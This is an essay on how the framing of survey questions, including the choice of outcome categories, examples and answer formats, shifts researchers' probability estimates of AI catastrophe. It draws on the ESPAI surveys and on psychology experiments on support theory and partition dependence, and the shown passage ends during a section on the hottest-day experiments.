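# How the definition of outcome categories shapes survey estimates of AI catastrophe

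## What the AI catastrophe surveys asked and what they reported

The most quoted expert estimate of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is a median of 5%. It comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The 5% is the median probability researchers gave that future progress in AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Disempowerment means that humanity loses control over its own future, which could happen without anyone dying. The question set no deadline for the catastrophe, and 1,321 of the researchers answered it.

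News reports left out disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, gives a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, though it warns that people mean different things by "doom". That figure comes from another version of the question, which set a 100-year limit but also included disempowerment. The median for that version was again 5%. A 14.4% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of extinction or disempowerment sound like competing estimates, but both come from the same survey.

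The probability a survey reports can depend on how its designers divide possible futures into categories, how they word each category and how respondents enter their answers. ESPAI is useful for studying these choices because its designers varied some of them at random.

### The survey and the people who answered it

AI Impacts has run ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the messages sent, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 potential respondents, of whom 2,778 (15%) answered. The 2022 round drew only on NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 respondents.

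Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, people alarmed about AI may have been more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses this concern at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology. She notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. She also calculates a worst case for dropouts, in which the least worried 5% all left before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

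That settles the concern about dropouts, but the evidence about people who never started the survey is indirect. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as the whole group, so the figure is not due to enthusiasts for the subject. Grace and colleagues also looked up a sample of non-respondents and report that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to answer as the average person on the list, and women 66% as likely. These gaps matter for how well the 5% represents the field, but much less for comparing two versions of a question, because the survey software assigned versions at random and both groups therefore have the same skew in who responded.

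AI Impacts had not published the results of the 2024 round by early December 2026. The *FAQ* lists them as "coming soon". When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that they should be out soon. The latest published answers in the series are therefore from 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025, but it covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

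### The questions that mention extinction

ESPAI contains two types of question that mention human extinction, and nearly every respondent answered one of each.

Respondents to the five-outcome question are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI is ESPAI's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The list starts with "extremely good", for which the survey gives the example of people flourishing much more than before, and ends with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The survey software did not let anyone who reached the question skip it.

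The extinction-or-disempowerment question comes at the end of the survey and asks respondents to type in a single probability. It has three versions. About half of the respondents received the general version, and the rest were split evenly between one about loss of control and one with a time limit.

| Outcome in the question | Cause | Assumption or time limit | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
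| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI | HLMI will exist at some point | 2,704 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 655 |

The split has caused confusion. Three quarters of the researchers answered one of the other two versions, but a reader who sees 655 answers to the version with the time limit may conclude that the rest declined to answer a question about extinction.

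Grace says disempowerment was added to cover scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. As a result, the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that this share is low, because some respondents named other outcomes in their written comments, and adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. If the share is low, headlines about wiping out humanity left out an important part of what respondents were asked.

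### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. For the question that produced the widely cited median of 5%, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times as high.

A hypothetical panel of five people can show why the mean is higher than the median. If they answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, the same as ESPAI's two figures. If the highest answer rose from 60% to 95%, the mean would rise to 23.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

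The real answers are skewed in the same way. They can't go below 0%, most are low, and a minority are much higher. Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which is larger than the mean, and an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) of 19 points. Since the median is 5%, the bottom of that span is between 0% and 5%, so the top must be between 19% and 24%. A quarter of the respondents therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 19% or more, which the median doesn't show.

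The median is useful for describing the typical researcher, and the mean for giving every researcher's probability the same weight, though a few very high answers can raise the mean considerably. The median can also miss shifts in opinion here because people tend to give round numbers. The 45th and 50th percentiles are both exactly 5%, so many people gave that answer, and Grace's calculation about dropouts depends on this. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question fell from 14% to 9%, while the median was 5% both times.

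Each respondent's five shares sum to 100%, so the five means must too, but the medians need not. The results page of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives means of 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, and medians that sum to 75%. Checking whether the parts of a survey answer match the whole therefore requires the means or, better, the individual answers.

### Different events and different questions about one event

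A survey designer can change the event, or keep the same event and change its description or how people answer. Adding "within the next 100 years" changes the event, because it excludes a catastrophe in 2200. Respondents can reasonably give a lower number for this version.

ESPAI's timing questions come close to describing the same event in two ways. The survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all human tasks better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do all human occupations better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues write that, insofar as the two questions describe the same event, this would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the answers changed because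 the question did. They are cautious about this interpretation because the occupation question also followed several questions about particular jobs and lacked an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed.

The answer format can matter just as much. Half the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probability for each. The first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

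Outside such experiments, surveys usually differ in several ways at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University using an adapted version of ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI. The paper lists several possible reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend, more than two years had passed since ESPAI, the question had an added parenthetical remark about "unimpeded" development, and respondents picked a range instead of typing a number. Self-selection seems to be the largest factor, but the data cannot separate its effect from the others.

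Probability theory offers one firm rule for sorting such cases. If event A is part of event B, so that B happens whenever A does, then the probability of A cannot exceed the probability of B. The reason is that B consists of A plus whatever else belongs to B:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A) ≥ P(A)

Extinction through AI is one form of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" through AI, so a person who gives the broader outcome a 5% probability must give extinction between 0% and 5%. The headlines reported this upper limit as the estimate for extinction. If no member of a group gives extinction a higher probability than the broader outcome, the group's median and mean for extinction can't be higher either, so the limit also applies to published summaries. When two randomly chosen groups each answer one of the questions, the extinction figure can be slightly higher by chance.

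One can try to extend the chain by a link: extinction, then extinction or disempowerment, then any extremely bad outcome. This needs an assumption, since somebody who expects machines to take over and treat people well might not call the result extremely bad. Most people presumably would. The five-outcome question also asks respondents to suppose that HLMI exists, while the extinction-or-disempowerment question does not. Write H for the arrival of HLMI, D for extinction or disempowerment through AI, and X for an extremely bad outcome. If only HLMI could bring about D, then

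P(D) = P(H) × P(D given H) ≤ P(D given H) ≤ P(X given H)

and the figure for "extremely bad" should be at least as high as the figure for extinction or disempowerment. If weaker AI could bring about D as well, the inequality could fail, but only for someone who thought D more likely in a world without HLMI than X is in a world with it. That would be a strange view. The reported means nonetheless run the wrong way, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment.

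The extinction-or-disempowerment question also had a general version and a narrower one. The general version asked about catastrophe from AI advances, and the narrower one asked only about catastrophe from an inability to control advanced AI. The general version covers more cases, since people might also use AI that they fully control to destroy each other. Yet the narrower version got a median of 10%, twice that of the general version. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the higher median cannot reflect consistent beliefs about the two events unless respondents read the questions differently than intended.

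In the *FAQ*, Grace reasons that if the median respondent gives 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%, so the answers to all three versions support one statement about the whole group. This inference is valid for people whose probabilities are coherent, but the answers about control suggest that these respondents' probabilities, as a group, are not. The statement still holds, because the people who got the general version gave a median of 5% directly.

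The rule fixes only the direction of a difference. The mean was 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it, as the rule requires. The rule doesn't show whether the 1.8-point gap reflects what researchers believe about the period after the next century or whether most of them hardly noticed the extra words.

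## Why descriptions and categories change probability judgments

The researchers who were asked about a catastrophe from uncontrollable AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about a catastrophe from AI of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. Psychologists have two main explanations for mismatches like this. People may judge the description they read instead of the event it describes, so a more detailed description gets a higher probability. They may also start by giving every category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little.

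### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, attached probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate the difference with an election. "The Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent candidate wins" can describe the same result, but a voter may think of different evidence for each. Under support theory, the voter can then give the two descriptions different probabilities, whereas ordinary probability theory requires the same probability for both.

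Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for it. That evidence may be hard data, such as a country's homicide rate, or an impression, such as how closely a student resembles a typical engineer. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A is the focal hypothesis, the outcome whose probability a person is judging, and B is the alternative. The formula assumes that exactly one of them is true. If A has a support of 1 and B a support of 3, the judged probability of A is 25%.

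The theory also assumes that unpacking a description, which means replacing it with a list of the specific ways the event could happen, usually increases its support. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives two reasons. The list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and it may lead them to give more weight to possibilities they already had in mind. Unpacking the focal hypothesis raises the judged probability of A by increasing s(A), while unpacking the alternative lowers it by increasing s(B).

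If a second question asks for the probability of B rather than A, with the same two descriptions, the answers still add to 1:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

In experiments, the probabilities people give for an event and its alternative usually add to about 1, as Brenner and Koehler note. This counts against the simpler idea that people exaggerate the probability of whatever a question asks about, since the two answers would then add to more than 1. But the result may be partly due to the percentage scale. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, points out that anyone who gives a number is in effect splitting 100 points between two hypotheses. That draws attention to the alternative, which the person might otherwise neglect.

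With more than two outcomes, a person's probability judgments need not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of four outcomes will happen, each has a support of 1, and a person judges each in a separate question. Each question compares one outcome with a residual category, "not this one", which groups the other three together. If grouping them halves their total support, the residual has a support of 1.5 instead of 3. The person then gives each outcome a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%. Psychologists call this subadditivity, because the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts.

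Koehler and colleagues found that the discount grows when the focal hypothesis is strong. Their explanation is that people with plenty of evidence for one outcome are less likely to go through the alternatives one by one. In their model, the fraction of the alternatives' support that survives packing is

d = 1 − b × s(A)

where b is a positive constant. Take b = 0.1 and four outcomes with a support of 2 each. Then d is 0.8 and the four probabilities add up to 118%. If new evidence raises every support to 5, d falls to 0.5 and the total rises to 160%. All four outcomes have become more probable at once, which can't happen in ordinary probability theory. Rapid progress in AI might be evidence of this kind, since it makes both very good and very bad futures easier to argue for.

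### Implicit and explicit subadditivity

The 1994 theory treated the support for a list as the sum of the supports for its items. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky relaxed this in 1997. If A1 and A2 are the two ways in which A can happen, the revised theory assumes, in the form Brenner and Koehler give it:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Their example for A is "Joe will fly to Miami this year". Adding "for business or for pleasure" doesn't change the event but can increase its support. The left-hand inequality, called implicit subadditivity, expresses this. The right-hand inequality, called explicit subadditivity, compares the list judged as a whole with the items judged one at a time. A person may find more evidence in total when considering the business trip and the pleasure trip separately than when considering the list.

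Implicit subadditivity matters when survey designers add details to the wording of a question, and explicit subadditivity matters when they divide one question into several.

### A worked example

Suppose a respondent's support is 2 for "AI catastrophe" and 18 for "no AI catastrophe" (all values in this example are invented). The respondent then gives AI catastrophe a probability of 2 / 20, or 10%.

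If the question replaces "AI catastrophe" with "a catastrophe through loss of control over AI, misuse of AI, or war involving AI", and these three cover every case, the support for catastrophe might rise to 3 and the answer to 3 / 21, or 14.3%. If the question keeps "AI catastrophe" but lists the other futures (AI brings prosperity, AI changes little, or AI progress stalls), the alternative's support might rise from 18 to 23, and the answer would fall to 2 / 25, or 8%.

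| Focal hypothesis | Alternative | Calculation | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | No AI catastrophe | 2 / (2 + 18) | 10% |
| Loss of control, misuse or war | No AI catastrophe | 3 / (3 + 18) | 14.3% |
| AI catastrophe | Prosperity, little change or stalled progress | 2 / (2 + 23) | 8% |
| Loss of control, misuse or war | Prosperity, little change or stalled progress | 3 / (3 + 23) | 11.5% |

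The respondent could also judge the three causes in separate questions. Suppose their supports are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, and the residual keeps a support of 18 in each question, as if the respondent forgot about the other two causes. The answers are then 8.16%, 6.25% and 4.26%, which add up to 18.67%. The same beliefs about the same event have now produced estimates of 10%, 14.3% and 18.67%. The rise to 14.3% comes from implicit subadditivity. The further rise to 18.67% comes mostly from explicit subadditivity, since the three supports add up to 3.6 and the list's support was only 3.

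Support theory doesn't identify which of these answers is best. A list can remind people of possibilities they overlooked, but it may also lead them to give remote ones too much weight. Listing both sides equally thoroughly seems fairest, though it is hard to do because there is no natural measure of how thorough a list of possible futures is.

### The pull toward equal shares

Someone who knew nothing about n categories would have no reason to favour any of them and would give each a probability of 1/n, which is called the ignorance prior. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people who do know something still start from this prior and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on the partition, the way the question divides up the possible outcomes. This effect is called partition dependence.

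Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such an answer as a weighted average:

P = w(1/n) + (1 − w)q

Here q is the probability the person would give without the bias, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal shares. With w = 0.2, the formula gives these answers:

| Judgment without the bias (q) | 2 categories | 5 categories | 10 categories |
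|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 40% | 42% | 36% | 34% |

The pull toward an equal share for each category raises probabilities below that share and lowers those above it. Small probabilities are distorted most in relative terms. With five categories, a respondent who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% reports nearly 5%, while one who believes it is 40% reports slightly less than 40%.

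If k of the n categories count as catastrophes, their combined equal share is k/n. A respondent with q = 10% who sees one category for catastrophe and one for everything else answers 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. If the question splits catastrophe into loss of control, misuse and war, three of the four categories are catastrophes, and the respondent's total for catastrophe rises to 0.2 × 3/4 + 0.8 × 10%, or 23%.

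People may think of a different number of categories than a question lists. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, suggest that people normally think of two, the event happening and the event not happening, because that division is always available. They are more likely to count every outcome when a question lists the outcomes or its wording brings the whole set to mind. For example, "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities and a starting estimate of 1/2, while "The hottest day of next week will be Sunday" suggests seven days and a starting estimate of 1/7. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated experiments with wordings like these and found most of the effects again, though they were weaker.

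A question about one outcome therefore pulls answers toward 50%, even if the respondent could name ten alternatives. Equal shares can thus produce subadditivity even when the respondent has forgotten no possibilities. If a person judges five exclusive outcomes in five separate questions, with w = 0.2 and values of q that add up to 100%, each answer includes 10 percentage points from the pull toward 50%. The answers add up to 5 × 10% + 0.8 × 100%, or 130%. If the same person divides 100% among the five outcomes in a single question, the answers add up to 100%, but each is pulled toward 20%.

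### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Under support theory, a category's content matters because different words bring different evidence to mind, whereas under the weighted average only the number of categories matters, unless the wording also changes q. Adding an example to an existing category should therefore change its support but not the equal shares, while splitting a category without bringing new evidence to mind should change only the equal shares. For example, splitting "below 7,000" for a stock index into "below 6,500" and "6,500 to 7,000" gives people no new information. Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for quantities like this as well as for separate events. They conclude that availability (events come to mind more easily when the question names them), ambiguous categories, or respondents guessing what the researcher wants can't fully explain it.

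Respondents' knowledge should also help to tell the two explanations apart. The weight w should shrink as people learn more about a subject. Fox and Clemen found that it did, although top experts in decision analysis still showed the bias. Support theory does not imply the same decline. In Koehler and colleagues' model, evidence that strengthens the case for every outcome increases subadditivity, so a well-informed respondent could be more prone to it than a novice.

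Another sign that people are simply counting the possibilities is that they answer exactly 1/2 or 1/n. Fox and Levav argue that only counting explains the many such answers to their probability puzzles. In an AI survey, though, an answer of 50% or 20% could also come from rounding.

The mechanisms can work together. Fox and Levav describe a formula, which Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had proposed in 2003, that combines them as odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't):

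odds of A = (k/m)^(1 − λ) × (s(A)/s(B))^λ

Here k is the number of categories in A, m is the number in the alternative, the supports reflect only the person's evidence, and λ is the weight on that evidence. With supports of 2 for catastrophe and 18 for the alternative, and λ = 0.8, the judged probability of catastrophe is 14.7% when there are two categories and 11.6% when catastrophe is one of five. The weighted average gave 18% and 12%, so both formulas give a lower probability with five categories. For people who see no evidence for an outcome, the odds formula gives 0%, while the weighted average gives 4% if the outcome is one of five categories.

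Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, goes further and derives both effects from one assumption. A person in his model has a settled probability π for every event but also prefers to stay noncommittal, and reports

P(A) = π(A)^λ / (the sum of π^λ over all the categories in the question)

When λ is below 1, this model is a special case of support theory with s = π^λ, and it pulls reported probabilities toward equal shares. If π is 10% for catastrophe and λ is 0.8, a person reports 14.7% when catastrophe is a single category. If the survey splits catastrophe into three equally likely kinds, the person's reports for them total 17.7%. Suleymanov applied the model to experimental data on coin flips and found that a single λ didn't fit every partition. He thinks people may be sure about a broad category and much less sure about its subdivisions. If so, nobody can estimate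 the bias from one survey question and subtract it from the answers to another.

### Objections and replies

A longer description may give respondents information that justifies changing their answers. A researcher who reads "loss of control, misuse or war" learns what the survey's designers count as an AI catastrophe, and perhaps learns of a new danger. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai consider this possibility in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. If a question asks about travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", a reader might think it means only Eastern Europe and correctly give a lower probability. To make the category clear, they spelled out the alternative, "as opposed to not travelling to any European city". They also asked participants directly which cases belonged to the category. Designers of AI surveys rarely take either precaution,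 so some wording effects may reflect reasonable differences in interpretation. Respondents would not be irrational in those cases, but the published number would still depend on the wording.

The categories can also convey information, since a designer who lists five outcomes presumably thinks all five deserve attention. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a model in which people imagine a limited number of cases and combine them with a neutral starting assumption about the categories, which makes a pull toward equal shares part of rational inference. Suppose someone imagines ten futures, one of them catastrophic, and the neutral assumption adds one extra case per category. The estimate is 2 out of 12, or 16.7%, with two categories, and 2 out of 15, or 13.3%, with five. The more futures the person imagines, the less the extra cases matter. This is a good defence of people who lean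 toward equal shares when they know little, but it doesn't settle which categories should get the extra cases. *How Many Alternatives?* argues that in many practical situations people can dispute any division of the possibilities, or find it incomplete. This surely applies to the long-run future of humanity.

A more damaging objection to support theory is that unpacking sometimes lowers a judgment, which psychologists call superadditivity. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing atypical examples lowered judgments, while listing typical ones made no difference. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Such cases violate the theory's assumption that s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2).

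Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people interpret categories narrowly. People think of typical examples when given only a general description, but when given a list, they think mainly of the listed items, which replace those examples. Listing typical items therefore changes the judgment little, because people would have thought of them anyway. Listing atypical items lowers the judgment if the evidence for them is weaker than for the examples they replace, and raises it if the evidence is stronger. In the worked example, suppose the respondent's support of 2 for AI catastrophe came from thinking about loss of control. If the description is instead "an AI-driven stock market crash that destroys civilization, or any other AI catastrophe", the support might drop to 1 and the answer to 1 / 19, or 5.3%.

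Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, suggest several changes to support theory. Support could be negative, new examples could displace old ones, or people could average the support of the examples instead of adding it up. Averaging easily explains the drop in judged probability, because a weak example lowers an average but can't lower a sum. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suspect that people add when they think about frequencies or reasons and average when they judge by resemblance. These changes keep the idea that people weigh evidence for descriptions but abandon the rule that listing examples can never lower a probability judgment. Predicting how an example in a survey question will affect answers therefore requires knowing how typical and how plausible respondents find it.

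A rival explanation, from *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), attributes subadditivity to random error in otherwise sound reasoning. Suppose a person recalls many cases and has a 10% chance of misreading each one, counting a catastrophe as a non-catastrophe or the reverse. If the true share of catastrophes is 10%, the expected estimate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. The weighted average with w = 0.2 and two categories also gives 18%, and the two formulas agree for every other value of q. A survey that asks only for a single probability can't distinguish this kind of error from a pull toward 50%; it would have to vary the number of categories.

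A coherent respondent need not show either effect, because support theory's inequalities allow equality and w can be zero. Both theories describe tendencies, so a person who has settled on 10% and repeats it for every wording doesn't refute them. But survey results can shift even if only some respondents are susceptible. Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer 10% whatever the categories are, and the other 20 give every category an equal share. With two categories, the mean is 18%, the same as if all 100 people had w = 0.2, but the median stays at 10%. So if the mean moves but the median doesn't, the cause may be a minority with a strong bias.

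### Predictions for AI surveys

The table applies both mechanisms to changes a designer could make to a question about AI's long-run effects. For support theory, it assumes that added examples are at least as plausible as the ones respondents would have thought of on their own.

| Change to the survey | Support theory | Pull toward equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Name kinds of catastrophe inside one category | Catastrophe gets more | No change |
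| Name kinds of good future inside one category | Catastrophe gets less | No change |
| Split catastrophe into several categories | Catastrophe gets more in total | Catastrophe gets more in total |
| Split the good futures into several categories | Catastrophe gets less | Catastrophe gets less |
| Ask about three or more exclusive outcomes in separate questions | Total above 100% | Total above 100% |
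| Reverse the order of the categories | No change | No change |

Both mechanisms also apply to ESPAI's two types of question. The extinction-or-disempowerment question names two forms of catastrophe and no other futures, which gives the focal hypothesis an advantage in support and makes the equal share 50%. The five-outcome question describes four alternatives to "extremely bad", which increases support for the alternatives and lowers the equal share to 20%. Under either mechanism, people whose unbiased probability is the same for both questions should give higher answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The reported means of 16.2% and 9% are in this order, although coherent answers should make "extremely bad" at least as probable as extinction or disempowerment. Since both mechanisms predict this order, the means can't show which one is responsible.

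The phrase "(e.g. human extinction)" is a better test case. If respondents add the example to what they already had in mind, it should raise the probability they give to an extremely bad outcome or leave it unchanged. If they interpret the category narrowly because of the example, they may leave out milder and more plausible disasters, such as a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, and give a lower probability. If they divide probability equally among the categories, the example should make no difference. Researchers could test these predictions by giving half of a survey's respondents the five categories without the examples in brackets.

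## Experiments on splitting and listing outcomes

Psychologists have tested such predictions since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI, such as why a car won't start, how long a patient will live, or which day next week will be hottest. Their results show how much answers can change, and whether the answers of people who know a subject well change less.

### Causes missing from a list

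In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiment. The full tree had six branches for specific causes of a car not starting: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delays came from each branch.

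Other students saw a pruned tree, missing three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Ignition faults still stop cars when a diagram omits them, so students with a pruned tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

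| Branches missing | Who answered | Given to "all other problems" | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 students | 7.8% | |
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 students | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel, engine | 26 students | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| None | 13 mechanics | 6.0% | |
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 mechanics | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The expected figure for "all other problems" is the total that people with the full tree gave to that category and the missing branches. Students with the full tree had put 39% of delays in the starting, ignition and mischief branches. When those branches were missing, "all other problems" gained only 6 points. The remaining branches took the rest, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw trees with missing branches also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

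A tendency to give each branch an equal share can't explain the whole shift. Each pruned tree merged four of the seven branches into one, leaving four in total. Students who ignored what they knew about cars and divided the delays evenly would therefore have lowered their total for the merged causes from 57% to 25%, a drop of 32 points. The actual drop was 33 points with one pruned tree and 38 with the other. The groups were small, so these figures are rough, but forgotten causes probably explain part of the shift.

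In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the error. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may assume that a credible diagram wouldn't omit anything important. The results mostly supported the first explanation. Unclear branches added to the error in some cases, and assumptions about credibility explained none of it. This is compatible with Fox and Clemen's view that failing to think of missing causes is only part of the explanation.

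The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), also covers the opposite change, presenting one branch as two. People judged the cause to be more important when it was split this way. A survey designer who splits "AI catastrophe" into two categories makes the same kind of change. ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question is closer to a heavily pruned tree.

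### Diagnoses and prognoses

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same neglect among doctors. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford University a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but the same illnesses got 69% in total on the long list, where they were split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above".

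Both mechanisms predict a rise, but the details suggest that both contributed. If the doctors had only drifted toward equal shares, the two diagnoses on both lists would have lost the same number of points. Instead, gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, while ectopic pregnancy, by subtraction, fell only from 19% to 15%. Presumably appendicitis was a more plausible alternative to gastroenteritis than to ectopic pregnancy, so it mattered which illnesses the researchers added as well as how many.

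This result is compatible with the finding by Sloman and colleagues that listing typical examples makes no difference and listing atypical ones lowers a judgment. Sloman's participants gave one probability for a whole list, while the doctors gave a separate probability for each illness. Typicality doesn't explain the different results, since appendicitis is a very typical cause of this pain. Naming examples inside a category is therefore a much less reliable way to raise its probability than asking for a separate probability for each example. ESPAI's "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" uses the less reliable method, because it only names an example in brackets.

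For their second experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues went to Tel Aviv University and described a 67-year-old farmer who had just had a heart attack. Each of 52 experienced physicians judged one of four outcomes, which between them covered every possibility:

| Outcome | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
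| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Every one of these means was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature. Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, because doctors know that a patient might live for five years. The researchers attribute the excess to the doctors focusing on the period they were asked about and giving it extra weight.

A constant pull toward 50% doesn't fit the numbers well either. The weighted average from Clemen and Ulu's model would need a weight of 0.64 on equal shares (50% for each question) to produce a total of 164% from four separate questions. Every answer would then be at least 32%, but the mean for dying in hospital was 14%, so the pull would have to be much weaker for that outcome than for the others.

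Two simpler explanations fit the evidence poorly. To test whether people exaggerate the chance of whatever they are judging, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same farmer, half about his chance of surviving the hospital stay and half about his chance of dying during it. The means were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, whereas exaggeration would have pushed the total above 100%. The physicians in Tel Aviv also had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome was likely, because they knew that colleagues were judging different outcomes.

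The effect also appeared in a medical decision. Another 148 Toronto students read about a journalist with a fever and a headache. One version mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and the other also mentioned four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Of the students who read the short version, 20% wanted a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. Both versions noted that many diagnoses were possible, so strictly speaking the two groups had the same information, though some students may have taken the longer list as advice about what to rule out.

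### The hottest day and the 2025 replication

In the fault-tree and hospital studies, the researchers changed what people read about the possible outcomes, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, changed only the sentence structure. Their weather question used the two wordings about Sunday that Fox and Levav later discussed. One wording suggests two outcomes with equal shares of 1/2, and the other suggests seven with equal shares of 1/7.

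Ninety-four people answered that question and two others of the same form, about the winner of a women's lacrosse league and the best-performing stock in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. Of the people who saw the wording that suggested many outcomes, 49% gave the probability that comes from dividing 100% equally among those outcomes, compared with 19% of the people who saw the yes-or-no wording.

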